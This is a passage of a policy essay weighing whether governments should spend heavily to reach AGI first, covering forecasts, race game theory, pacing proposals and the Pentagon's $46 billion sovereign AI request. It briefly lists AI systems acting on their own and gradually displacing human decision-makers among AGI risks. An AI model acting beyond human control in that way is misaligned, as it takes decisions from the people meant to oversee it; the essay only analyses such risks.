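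The formula also sets no limit on V. Someone who thinks AGI would decide who governs the world might put V at $1,000 trillion, roughly eight years of global output. With a = 0.1, the $46 billion would then be worth spending if p were above 0.046%, or about one chance in 2,200. Nobody can forecast well enough to tell such a chance from zero. At p = 5%, the same V would justify spending up to $5 trillion. Philosophers discuss a similar problem called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger persuades someone to hand over their wallet by promising an unimaginably large reward.

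A huge V supports opposite policies equally well. Someone who treats the $1,000 trillion as the loss from a catastrophe can justify spending almost any sum to prevent AGI. So a large V is a reason to take the subject seriously, but the choice of policy depends on what the money would change and whether the change would be for better or worse.

### How soon it might come

People who build frontier models give the earliest dates for AGI. On 25 November 2026, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. He defines Minimal AGI as a system that can do the mental tasks that people typically can. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, expects AGI within two to three years, by which he means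 a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing whether a system that had learned only what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

Outside forecasters gave much later dates for a different milestone. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests.

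Part of the gap comes from definitions. A system could meet Legg's standard while losing to the best tenth of lawyers, and a single occupation where AI lagged would delay the panel's milestone by years. Timing also matters, because the panel answered in April and May, before AI systems settled several long-open mathematical problems that autumn. Legg and Hassabis have the advantage of seeing unreleased systems, but they also work for a company that gains when investors and governments expect AGI soon.

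This disagreement matters less to the spending argument than it seems to. A forecaster whose median is 2050 could easily give the next five years a probability of several per cent, which is above the 0.92% threshold and not far from 9.2%. The Council on Foreign Relations writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that superintelligence "is not a given", but someone could accept that and still think superintelligence likely enough to plan for.

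A better objection is that AGI might arrive when forecast but transform little for decades. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products by organisations that have to change how they work. Adoption is usually slowest, as it was with electricity, and regulators and managers have good reasons to slow it further where errors kill people. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, p could be small over the useful life of today's chips, even if Legg's forecast comes true.

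The evidence so far fits their account well in offices, where executives who use AI do so for an hour or two a week. It fits less well in software and mathematics, because a model can find a flaw in a program without anyone having to redesign a factory. A government should therefore expect AI to transform hacking and some kinds of research well before it transforms national output. To the extent that slow adoption is what delays transformation, spending on training and on reorganising public services would also do more than spending to be first with a model.

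### How long a lead lasts

Leads in AI models have recently lasted months. Raschka put the gap between China's best downloadable model and the best closed ones at three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) reports a larger gap in cybersecurity, of six to seven months. Kyle Chan testified to a House committee in April that China's top models trailed the American frontier by "several months or more". These comparisons may understate the American lead, because the leading American companies have stronger models they have not released.

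Followers can also learn from the leader directly. In a November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a digest of the think tank's work, calls the method adversarial distillation. A developer gains unauthorised access to a strong model and uses it to improve a weaker one, typically by sending the strong model huge numbers of questions and training the weaker one on the answers. A company that sells access to its best model therefore gives rivals a way to catch up, but it would lose revenue by keeping the model private.

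The usual reply is that a lead of a few months could be enough once AI does much of the work of improving AI. Suppose one country is three months ahead, and reaching a certain level of AI triples the speed of its research. In the three months before its rival reaches that level, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in nine months at the old speed. The rival then speeds up too and stays three months behind, but the gap in ability is now three times as large, and it would keep growing if research kept accelerating.

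Being three times as capable as a rival for three months gives the leader a lasting advantage only if it uses that time to do something the rival cannot later undo, such as disabling the rival's computers or finding a way to destroy its nuclear forces. Otherwise the rival soon gains the abilities the leader had. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union, helped by spies, tested its own in 1949, but four years of monopoly did not produce permanent dominance.

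Security researchers who take AGI seriously also disagree about what the first state to build it would gain. In a 2025 paper for RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the Pentagon, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd listed five national security problems that AGI might create. Only one was a sudden "wonder weapon" that gives one state a decisive advantage. The others were slower shifts in power, amateurs who become able to build weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own, and instability on the way to AGI. A later RAND paper proposes a "rideout strategy" for getting through AGI's arrival. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), a blog review of that paper, says its main contribution is to challenge "winner-take-all" assumptions and highlights its focus on resilience and hedging.

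Jacob Stokes reaches a similar view in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, which examines several ways Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power as AGI emerges. He concludes that a state could turn AGI into geopolitical dominance only if it put the technology to use in its armed forces and economy and kept its allies while doing so.

The evidence is therefore stronger for a large advantage than for a lasting one. A short advantage still matters to a government facing a war or a wave of cyberattacks, but V should be the value of being ahead for some months, which is far less than the value of being ahead permanently.

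### What public money could change

A government that wants to reach AGI first has to speed up work that companies are already funding. The largest American cloud companies planned to spend $660 billion on AI data centres in 2026, or $46 billion about every 25 days. If progress depended only on money, a $46 billion public programme would bring AGI forward by less than a month, which would change who is first only if the two sides were almost level. Progress also depends on electricity, chips and talent, which are scarce, so some of the public money would go to outbidding private buyers for them.

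The same money could do more if the government spent it on things companies neglect. Protecting American models from extraction is a good example. If extraction has helped Chinese developers as much as the House committee thinks, protecting the models could lengthen the American lead by more than 25 days, for far less than $46 billion. Companies have a reason to protect their models, but they don't bear all the harm to national security when that protection fails.

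Public money can also prepare the state for a technology that it did not create. Buchanan told Klein that AI was basically the first revolutionary technology in a century that the Defense Department had not funded. Paying for nuclear weapons, the early internet and GPS had given officials an understanding of each technology and some power over its direction, neither of which they get by default with AI. This is a good argument for spending on expert staff, classified computers and independent tests, but a weaker one for paying to develop a model, since the companies will do that anyway.

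The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* objects that talk of a race has already made the US government the "chief enabler" of American AI companies, through investment and regulatory inaction. The institute, which is critical of the industry, thinks such talk also gives officials an excuse to ignore what current AI is doing to the public. Officials who believe in AGI don't have to neglect those effects, but a minister who expects it in two years will find it easy to postpone a decision about automated welfare checks.

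### What waiting would cost

Governments can usually pay a smaller sum now so that they can act quickly later, a choice the last premise leaves out by assuming they must either spend everything now or do nothing. Economists call the value of keeping this ability to act "option value". It is high when the facts are uncertain, when they will soon become clearer, and when a mistake would be hard to reverse.

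For the programme that costs $46 billion, with p at 10% and a × V at $500 billion, spending the full sum today has an expected gain of $50 billion, or $4 billion after costs. Alternatively, the government could spend $5 billion on sites, grid connections, security and expert staff, and wait two years to see whether transformative AI is coming. If it is, the government then spends the $46 billion and, because it is late, gets only 80% of the benefit, or $400 billion. That leaves $354 billion, which at a 10% chance is worth $35.4 billion. Subtracting the initial $5 billion gives an expected net gain of $30.4 billion, more than seven times as much as from spending everything at once.

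Waiting does better because in nine cases out of ten the government never spends the $46 billion. In this example, waiting remains the better choice until delay destroys about 73% of the benefit. Someone who believes that the first state to reach AGI wins for ever can reasonably think that delay would destroy nearly all of the benefit, so the case for spending now depends on how long a lead lasts. It also depends on whether there would be any warning, because a government could not decide later if transformative AI came before anyone recognised it.

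A government that is unsure when transformative AI will arrive should keep its options open by first buying what takes long to obtain and keeps its value. A grid connection, a secure building and a trained team will still be useful in five years. Chips should come last, because today's chips will not be worth much by then.

In *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, Buchanan similarly defended export controls as a "robustly good thing" to do early to "buy the space" for later decisions. He also saw no contradiction in expecting a transformative technology without having a "14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. Klein was frustrated that such a dramatic forecast had led to so little policy. But policymakers who do not know what will be needed have good reason to choose measures that work in many futures, provided that those measures exist and someone keeps them ready.

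*AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report, likewise advises governments to prepare for a full range of outcomes, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. It warns that adopting AI too slowly could lead to economic and military decline, while adopting it too much could gradually displace human decision-makers. Spending to prevent the first danger could therefore worsen the second.

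### When rivals have to race

Officials often speak as if competition with China left them no choice. Whether that is true depends on what each side would gain by racing while the other does not. In the tables below, "racing" means developing AGI as fast as possible, and "pacing" means developing it more slowly, with checks. The first number in each cell is America's score and the second is China's. Higher scores are better.

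In the first table, whoever races alone gets a large and lasting advantage.

| | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America paces | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| America races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

America scores higher by racing whether China paces itself (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 1). China faces the same choice, so both race and score 2, when both could have scored 3 by pacing themselves. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which the incentives alone are enough to cause a race. Even proof that China was not racing would not persuade America to slow down, because America would still prefer to win.

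In the second table, a lead is short and hurried development is dangerous, so each side gains less from winning a race than from both advancing more slowly.

| | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America paces | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| America races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

America now does best to match China's choice, whether that is to pace or to race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. If q is the chance that China will pace, America's expected payoff is 1 + 3q from pacing and 2 + q from racing, so pacing is better when q is above one half. Two governments that both want to go slowly can still end up racing if each doubts that the other will go slowly.

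Evidence about China's intentions therefore matters far more in the second table. Chan told Congress that the goal of Chinese policymakers is "not to achieve AGI" but to use AI across many industries and services. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly finds that Chinese developers are competing in other ways, partly because of limits on their industry and partly because of Beijing's priorities. Kuiken's advice to assume that China could be ahead at any time amounts to choosing a low q before looking at the evidence. This is prudent for a military planner, but it means that no report about China's plans could end the race, and Chinese planners can follow the same rule.

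Threats can change the scores. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that saw a rival close to a strategic monopoly on AI could sabotage the project, for instance with a cyberattack, and the risk of sabotage would discourage both states from seeking a monopoly. This risk would lower the score for racing alone in the first table. If that score fell from 4 to below 3, neither side would want to break away from mutual pacing.

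This kind of deterrence requires each state to see what the other is building and recognise when it becomes intolerable. An improved training method, unlike a missile silo, can't be seen from space. A false alarm could also start the conflict that the threat is meant to prevent. Schmidt also founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington policy group whose memo *Big Ideas to Ensure America Wins the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Competition* (2025) urged "moonshot" programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project. Two months later, however, he and his co-authors warned that an openly declared Manhattan Project for AGI would provoke rivals to respond.

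Which table is closer to the truth depends on how long leads last and how dangerous rushing is. Leads in 2026 are short, which favours the second table unless self-improving AI makes a lead of a few months decisive. Specialists disagree about where the danger lies. The papers in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), which Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania commissioned with RAND, consider whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself.

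### The same belief as a reason to slow down

Some of the people who most firmly expect transformative AI have asked governments to help slow it down. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk.

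Amodei set out a detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier companies would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and host independent evaluators, and the government could block dangerous training. A company with a much stronger new model would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

The proposed wait is about as long as the three-month lead over the best downloadable model. If Chinese developers did not wait too, an American company could lose most of that lead each time it complied, though its unreleased models would give it some margin. If they did wait, nobody would fall behind. The plan would therefore set American companies back in a prisoner's dilemma, but would do them little harm in a stag hunt with enough trust for both sides to wait.

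David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that big companies want rules that protect them from competitors. Audits and resident evaluators are a heavier burden on small companies, but the waiting period would restrain whichever company had the strongest model, which would often be one of the companies asking for it.

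On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed instead that the leading companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring this with perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

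Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He said relying on it would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards. That training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text.

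The Trump administration has mostly drawn the opposite conclusion from the same expectations. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that Trump put off his first order on AI oversight in May because he feared it would weaken America's advantage. When the White House announced the "super intelligence" order and an industry accord in September, Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The Truthdig opinion piece *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that an administration that treats technological primacy as a matter of national security can dismiss any slowdown as strategically dangerous.

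A government that expects transformative AI soon could spend its money on making a slowdown verifiable. It could pay for ways to detect large training runs, inspectors who understand them, and tests that both countries trust. These measures would probably cost much less than $46 billion. In the second table, they would raise q, which is how likely each side thinks the other is to hold back. In the first table, each side would still prefer to race, so the measures would do little good unless they came with penalties large enough to make racing alone a bad choice.

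## What budget decisions reveal about motive

The $46 billion in the examples above is the amount the Pentagon asked Congress for in April 2026 to build AI computing capacity under its own control. Money spent on data centres can't also buy missiles, so the request is evidence of motive, but only if other motives would have led to a different budget.

A government that funds AI for demonstrated returns is likely to spend most of the money on systems that are already in use and work well. One that expects future returns is likely to buy general capacity, such as data centres and chips, before anyone has proved what it will be good for. If the motive is rivalry, spending is likely to rise when a rival is reported to be gaining and level off when the rival is reported to be behind.

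These predictions overlap. A successful system may need more computers, and a government may want general capacity because a rival is building it. The reasons officials give for each sum, and the uses they assign to it, help to tell the motives apart.

### The Pentagon's four requests

For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested $1.45 trillion, including $350 billion that Congress would have to provide through reconciliation. The four AI and drone requests in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) add up to $102.5 billion, or 29% of the reconciliation money.

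| Request | Amount | Reason given | Uses named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone Dominance | $53.6 billion | Lessons from recent conflicts | Buying drones, stopping enemy drones, logistics, training, control software |
| Sovereign AI infrastructure | $46.0 billion | To "build enduring strategic advantage"; to end scattered purchases of chips | Data centres, regional computing centres, portable computers for the field |
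| AI-enabled deterrence | $2.4 billion | To "accelerate disruptive capabilities" | Classified |
| Pace-setting projects | $0.5 billion | To "stay ahead of our adversaries" | Cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing, maintenance |

The drone request fits the demonstrated-returns explanation best, because drones have already changed how armies fight in Ukraine. But most of the money is not for AI. The Pentagon wants $16.9 billion to buy uncrewed systems, $14.4 billion to protect more than 250 sites from enemy drones, $13.5 billion for logistics and $4.3 billion for people and training. It wants $4.5 billion, about 8% of the total, for the software and interfaces that let autonomous systems work together.

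The $46 billion looks much more like spending on expectations. The Pentagon lists the kinds of computing it wants, but not the military tasks they would be used for. It wants a backbone of shared infrastructure, computers in containers that troops can take into the field, and regional centres at home and abroad that would support a "strategic training core" and work alongside the commands that run operations. The word "training" suggests that the Pentagon plans to train models or adapt existing ones, but it does not say which models or what they would do better than those it can already buy.

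The Pentagon also argues that buying separate clusters of GPUs, the chips that run most AI, is "operationally inefficient and fiscally unsustainable". That is plausible, because shared chips spend less time idle. But its case for the $46 billion lacks the estimate of savings that an efficiency argument should include.

"Sovereign" is also a loose description, because contractors would own and run some of the facilities in the request. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* takes the word to mean computers that the government owns and controls outright. Owning the other facilities would protect the Pentagon if a cloud company withdrew its service, but it would not have helped much in the dispute with Anthropic, which was about a model.

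Systems with a track record would get far less than sovereign AI. PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*, a digest of defence news, reports a request for just over $1.5 billion to give more people access to the Maven targeting system. The sovereign AI request is about 30 times as large as that, and 92 times as large as the request for the pace-setting projects, which are meant to use AI for specific jobs.

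Part of this difference arises because software licences cost less than data centres, and Maven needs computers too. Its use rose steeply during the war with Iran, and an agency that orders more computers only when it has no spare capacity will wait years for them. Some of the $46 billion may therefore be meant to meet existing demand. The Pentagon could show how much by publishing the computing needs of its current users, but it has not tied the request to those needs in its public justification.

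The evidence that rivalry motivates the spending is weaker than the politics of AI would suggest. The Pentagon names no rival in its case for the $46 billion, and it mentions adversaries only beside the smallest of the four requests. Defence Blog links the programme to China's military AI, but that is the outlet's interpretation. Rivalry probably plays some part, since a "strategic advantage" has to be over somebody, but there is no sign that the sum responds to something China has recently done.

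### Why the procurement tables show $4.2 billion

The "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence (AI) Infrastructure" line in the Pentagon's procurement tables is for $4.2 billion, less than a tenth of the programme. Because the Pentagon split the money among three accounts, it is easy to mistake that line for the whole programme, as Defence Blog did.

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the military's networks, would spend the $4.2 billion on equipment. Another $12.3 billion would go to the same agency for operations and maintenance, so it does not appear in the procurement tables. The largest part, $29.5 billion, is in those tables but under "Major Equipment, OSD", a general heading for the defense secretary's office.

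The Department of War's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026) call this largest part the "AI Arsenal". The money would pay for data centres at several sites, built at the same time and secure enough for the most sensitive intelligence, and for the GPUs and AI supercomputers inside them. A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the infrastructure would support AI across the whole federal government, and cited the White House's AI Action Plan as a reason to build it (*DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*). The expectations explanation predicts this offer of capacity to agencies that have not yet said how they would use it.

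The same budget book lists an item called "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal Strategy Development" with no regular funding for 2027. The name suggests that officials were still working out a strategy when they asked for the money, though budget labels are not always precise.

The forward estimates are odder, because they include too little to replace much of a $29.5 billion stock of chips and buildings as it ages. Regular funding for the whole equipment heading is $213 million in 2027 and totals less than $1.2 billion over the following four years. One explanation is that the Pentagon expects the first payment to last. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* describes the $46 billion as a "multi-year" investment. Spread over five years, that is $9.2 billion a year, still more than all open federal AI spending in 2024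 by Stanford HAI's count.

### What Congress chose to pay for

The House Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) came first, in June. It would provide $1 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the office behind the drone programme, matching the Pentagon's request in the regular budget. The committee also promised "maximum support" for six technologies, including applied AI, without giving a sum. The committee's summary of the bill has no line for sovereign AI infrastructure.

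House appropriators did not reject the AI programme, because they had no regular request for it. The Congressional Research Service explains that the armed services committees, not the appropriations committees, write the defence part of a reconciliation bill. Federal Budget IQ's *DISA's Expanding Budget* reports that the appropriators fully funded DISA's regular request. It warns that seeking money for a critical capability outside the normal process greatly increases the risk of getting little or none.

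Senators made a more revealing choice in November. In a draft bill, they moved nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation requests into the regular budget. The summary, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, lists the largest items:

- $40.6 billion for new multiyear munitions contracts
- $9.4 billion for Golden Dome, the planned missile defence system
- $5.7 billion for F-35 fighter aircraft
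- $3 billion more for the autonomous-warfare group

These items come to $58.7 billion, which leaves about $10 billion of the transfer for everything else. Even if all of that went to sovereign AI infrastructure, it would cover only 22% of the $46 billion. The senators found about 93% of the $43.4 billion in reconciliation money that the Pentagon had requested to start the multiyear munitions contracts, but about 6% of the reconciliation money requested for the drone programme.

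The senators added $92 billion to their priorities but kept the bill's total almost equal to the regular request, so they had to find the money elsewhere in the budget. They did this partly by funding several ships, including a Columbia-class submarine, in instalments. Their willingness to delay payments on a submarine to buy interceptors shows a real preference for the interceptors.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* gives two main reasons for moving the money. Military operations in 2026 had shown how low American munitions stocks were, and manufacturers will not expand their factories without steady orders. The committee calls multiyear contracts paid for with one-time money "at best, a contradiction in terms". It adds that the Pentagon had legally committed only half of its 2025 reconciliation money almost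 a year after Congress provided it.

The argument for steady funding applies equally to AI, because a data centre needs electricity, staff and new chips every year, and a single payment soon runs out. But the committee's list of areas that need predictable increases includes munitions, drones, shipbuilding and alliances, and not AI infrastructure. The list is not exhaustive, and the senators may have thought that companies were already building enough data centres. Still, when money was short, they put a measured shortage of missiles ahead of most of a large investment in computing whose returns were uncertain.

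Rivalry does not explain the difference between the two. The senators justify their bill by citing the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but they use that threat to argue for interceptors and ships. Fear of a rival can raise the whole defence budget without determining how much of it should go to AI.

### Will reconciliation pass?

Most of the $46 billion therefore still depends on a reconciliation bill. *'A terrible risk'* (Novelly, 2026) reported that Senate appropriators were warning about relying on one as early as June. House Republicans then proposed a much smaller bill with $60 billion for defence, which would not have covered even the AI and drone requests, let alone the rest of the $350 billion. *Trump pushes $350B military bill* (Mesa, 2026) reported that the House approved the budget resolution for that bill by two votes, but the Senate did not vote on a budget resolution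 before the midterm elections.

Democrats won the midterms and will take control of Congress in January 2027. On 6 November, *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* (McDougall, 2026) judged a reconciliation bill "likely off the table" and reported that the expected next chair of the House Armed Services Committee was discussing a $1 trillion cap on defence spending. Six days later, Trump told Senate Republicans to pass the $350 billion defence package immediately. Hegseth called it the minimum needed, but *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (Rainey, 2026) reported that some Pentagon officials were already working with congressional committees on a smaller budget.

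The committee's current Republican chair, Mike Rogers, has since said that the $350 billion bill is "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) on 19 November. He thought any bill that passed would have to be smaller and cover the shortfall that operations in Venezuela and Iran had left in the defence budget. So far, belief in general AI capacity has been strong enough to produce a very large request, but not an appropriation.

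### Government stakes in AI companies

If officials expected AI to make enormous profits, the simplest way for the government to benefit would be to own shares in AI companies. American officials have proposed this, and as a small step in that direction, the Pentagon's budget request includes $1 billion to start a National Security Investment Fund, which would "invest in and generate returns from" technologies useful to both the economy and the military.

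The Pentagon openly expects the fund to earn a financial return, saying that it will need no further money from Congress after 2027. The fund would then rely on returns from its first investments and proceeds from an "asset monetization program". This promise is less bold than it sounds, because those proceeds may keep the fund going even if its investments do badly. The budget also describes an Economic Defense Unit that would use money from the fund and other programmes to "take ownership stakes" and pay for new factories.

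AI is a minor part of this plan. The Pentagon's overview puts AI hardware and quantum computing in a long list that also includes minerals, energy and advanced manufacturing. The fund's stated purpose in the separate budget book for the defense secretary's office is to correct underinvestment in factories, energy, communications and logistics, with no mention of AI. If a tenth of the fund went to AI hardware, that would be $100 million, less than a quarter of one per cent of the sovereign AI request.

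A government can also take a stake in a company for reasons other than profit. It may want a say in where the company builds or whom it sells to, or it may ask for shares because taking them is easier to defend than giving money away. In August 2025 the US government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, paying mostly with grants it had already awarded. Because that money was already promised, the deal is weak evidence of how much officials expected the shares to earn. A better test of the AI proposals would be whether the government pays new money at the market price, and whether it would keep the shares if they gave it no influence over the company.

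The Pentagon's $46 billion request for chips is evidence against profit as the main motive. Chips lose most of their value within a few years whatever happens, so buying them makes sense only if the Pentagon expects to use them. A government that mainly wanted a financial return would buy shares in AI companies, which would gain value if the industry's hopes came true.

### Lobbying, procedure and secrecy

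The Pentagon's request is weaker evidence of priorities than the Senate's draft, because the department had to give up little to make it. The $350 billion in reconciliation money was an addition to the regular budget, so officials could request data centres without cancelling a ship. They also had a reason to start high, because they could expect Congress to bargain them down.

The choice of procedure was partly political. The White House's *Fiscal Year 2027 Topline* (2026) says that reconciliation, which needs only a majority, stops Democrats from demanding other spending in return for defence increases. Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller, gave a more technical reason. He said the department used reconciliation for things that were "kind of a one-time plus up" and wanted flexibility about when to commit the money. His description fits building a data centre better than buying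 munitions, which armies need every year.

Putting AI in the reconciliation request doesn't show that officials cared less about it, since they put urgently needed interceptors there too. Janes reported that Hurst also listed AI and data infrastructure among "presidential priorities", along with Golden Dome and drones. The budget may therefore reflect the president's motives rather than the officials' own. An official who doubts that AI will transform warfare may still ask for $46 billion if they know the president wants it.

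Lobbying is harder to rule out, because it can produce the same spending pattern as belief in AGI. Companies that sell chips and data centres want the government to buy general capacity before it has decided how to use it, and an expectation of transformative AI helps them sell it. Agencies can also gain. DISA would receive $16.5 billion of the AI money, more than two and a half times its regular request of $6.2 billion. This does not prove that suppliers or the agency shaped the request, but a large computing budget is not enough to show that officials believe in AGI.

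Secrecy makes the rivalry explanation the hardest to check against public budgets. The Pentagon's best reason for the $46 billion might be an intelligence report about a Chinese data centre, but it could not cite that report in a public budget. The $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence" could be a direct response to such a report, or it could pay for a weapon that has already passed its tests. Outsiders cannot tell which, so that request is not evidence for or against any of the three explanations.

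If Congress ever provides the money, the contracts would be better evidence of motive than the budget request. Buying chips before choosing the models or tasks they will serve would suggest that the government is spending because of what it expects from AI. If the first centres instead go to commands that have run out of computing power for systems they already use, existing demand would be the better explanation.

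## The argument that expectations sustain the spending

Critics of the AI industry are not surprised that the Pentagon asked for $46 billion of computing capacity without naming the military tasks it would perform. They think promises about future AI have taken the place of evidence in such decisions, and that the people who make the promises profit when governments believe them. At its strongest, their argument has four premises:

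1. Governments spend more on AI than its measured returns would justify.
2. Promises about what AI will do later fill the gap.
3. The people who make those promises gain from the money.
4. Other states then cite the spending as proof that they must spend too.

If all four are true, spending can keep growing without results, because each country's budget helps to justify the next country's. This does not mean the money is wasted, although most people who make the argument think a good deal of it is.

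### Who makes the argument

The AI Now Institute comes closest to holding all four premises. *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* (2025) describes governments and investors pouring billions into "a speculative AI industry without a clear business model". *AI Arms Race 2.0* says that talk of a race with China wins American companies "patronage" from their own government, and potentially from many others that want to compete. It also protects them from regulation, because they can accuse anyone who asks for accountability of harming the national interest.

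Other groups focus on how the state supports the industry. The Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* (2026) says government purchasing, particularly for the military and surveillance, helps prop up the industry's business model. If that is right, a government contract is weak evidence that a product is worth its price. Data & Society (2026), a research institute, finds "extraordinary levels of market intervention" in Washington and warns of an emerging "Big AI State" that uses public power to sustain private investment.

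Scholars of arms-race rhetoric write more about regulation than about government spending. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view that outpacing a rival matters so much that states should minimise any rule that might slow their own developers. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who writes that the story of a US-China race for dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". He thinks the real race to AGI is mainly between American companies, and that many prominent promoters of the US-China story stand to benefit from it.

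*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) concludes that shared assumptions about what AI would do served as a substitute for evidence in the US Senate's hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. The participants never settled on a definition of AI, but they predicted that it would help cure cancer and stop climate change, and that it would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. The $14 quadrillion figure, however, came from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who was there to warn the senators about AI, so enormous promises do not come only from people who profit from them.

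Some critics accept much of the official case. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, grants that "the competition with China is real and the risks are genuine". He questions whether the first country to reach AGI would win a permanent advantage, an objection that could hold even if everyone who promised that advantage did so in good faith.

### How a promise becomes a requirement

The sociology of expectations studies how predictions about a technology affect its development. The field's central idea, that people convert promises into requirements, comes from *Promising technology* (Van Lente, 1993).

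The process starts with a general promise, such as AI speeding up science. The promise attracts funders, who give researchers money and some protection from demands for immediate results. Funders and users then turn the promise into specific targets, which other organisations begin to plan around. Later they compare results with the targets, revise the promise up or down, and start again. In the Genesis Mission, for example, the promise of faster science became an order to show a platform working on one challenge within 270 days. A scientist who doubted the promise still had good reason to apply, because the new money was there.

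Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, call expectations "generative" because they guide work, make it look legitimate and attract investment. A prediction can therefore help make itself true. If enough investors expect larger models to succeed, they pay for more chips, which make the models better. Partners that have spent money also have a reason to repeat the prediction. A utility that has built a power line for a data centre, for example, will lose money if the data centre never opens.

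Governments have behaved this way with other technologies. One of Van Lente's cases was the worldwide race to develop high-definition television, in which Japan and Europe each backed an analogue system. A digital system developed in the United States made both obsolete.

Promises often survive missed deadlines. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) studied the transplanting of animal organs and tissues into people, which had gone from great hope to disappointment. They found that people use their memories of old predictions to argue about the future. A supporter of AI can say, perhaps correctly, that earlier programmes failed because computers were too slow, which turns an old failure into a reason to buy faster computers.

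Vague promises last longest because their supporters can reinterpret them. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that AGI's promoters set their promises so far in the future, and define them so loosely, that hardly anyone can check them now. This describes talk of transforming civilisation quite well, but not Shane Legg's forecast of "Minimal AGI", which has a definition and a date, 2028. People will soon be able to check that forecast if they keep to the definition.

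American policy shows how a promise can outlive its original reasoning. Some of President Biden's officials wanted to slow China down because they believed the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Under President Trump, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan dismissed talk of AGI arriving soon as a harmful distraction that events had in effect disproved, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The race continued, but winning it now meant getting the rest of the world to use American technology.

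This theory has limits as a criticism of AI spending, though, because promises also attracted money and partners to technologies that worked. Sociologists can show that officials are acting on expectations, but not whether those expectations are correct.

### From a company's submission to a budget request

OpenAI was using the race argument before it released ChatGPT. Transformer, citing the *New Yorker*, reports that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep pace. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". OpenAI raised the billions from private investors instead, including $13 billion from Microsoft.

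The company had a more receptive audience in March 2025, when the White House was collecting comments for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal. The company cited beating China as a reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and loosen copyright restrictions on training data.

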